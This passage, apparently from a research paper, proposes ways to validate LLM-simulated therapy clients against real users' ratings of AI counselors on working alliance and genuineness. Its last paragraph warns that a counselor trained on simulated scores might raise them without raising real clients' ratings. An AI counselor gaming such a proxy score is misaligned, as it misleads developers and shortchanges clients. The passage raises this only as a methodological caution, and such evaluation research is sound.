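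Simulated clients that track trust explicitly are easier to examine. Sabour and colleagues, for example, raise a client's trust after a respectful remark. Researchers could test whether people react this way by asking real clients how much they trusted the therapist after the same remark, and correct the rule if it is wrong.

### A check against real users

Before using simulated scores, researchers would have to compare them with ratings from people who had used the same AI counselors and knew they were AI. They could recruit users for several counselors and have each user fill in an intake form, talk to the counselor, and complete the WAI-SR and some items on genuineness. They would then build a simulated client for each user from the intake form alone. ClientCAST builds its profiles from session transcripts, which is reasonable for imitating a client but would spoil this test because a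 transcript already contains the client's reactions to a counselor.

The simulated clients would talk to the same counselors and complete the same questionnaires as real users. If a developer only wants to choose the better of two versions, simulated and real users would have to agree on which is better across many pairs, since guessing would be right half the time. Predicting an individual's score is harder. Reasonable targets are correlations of about .5, as in CARE, and a smaller error than guessing the average every time, which GPT-4o failed to achieve. Researchers should also check whether the simulated scores predict users' ratings better than something trivial, such as the length of the counselor's replies.

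Genuineness needs a more specific test, in which researchers change one thing known to affect people. They could have a chatbot claim to share the user's worries, as Seitz did, and see whether simulated clients also find it warmer but less authentic. They could also tell half of the simulated clients that the counselor is human. Researchers could test the alliance with Laura, whose sociable version raised the bond score but not agreement on goals or tasks. If simulated clients scored the sociable version higher on all three, they would be reacting to friendliness in general.

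A test of simulated clients would need new experiments whose results were not yet public, because language models may have been trained on reports of the published ones. Researchers would also have to repeat the test after replacing the model that plays the client, and after training a counselor on the simulated scores, since that training might raise the scores without raising ratings from real clients.
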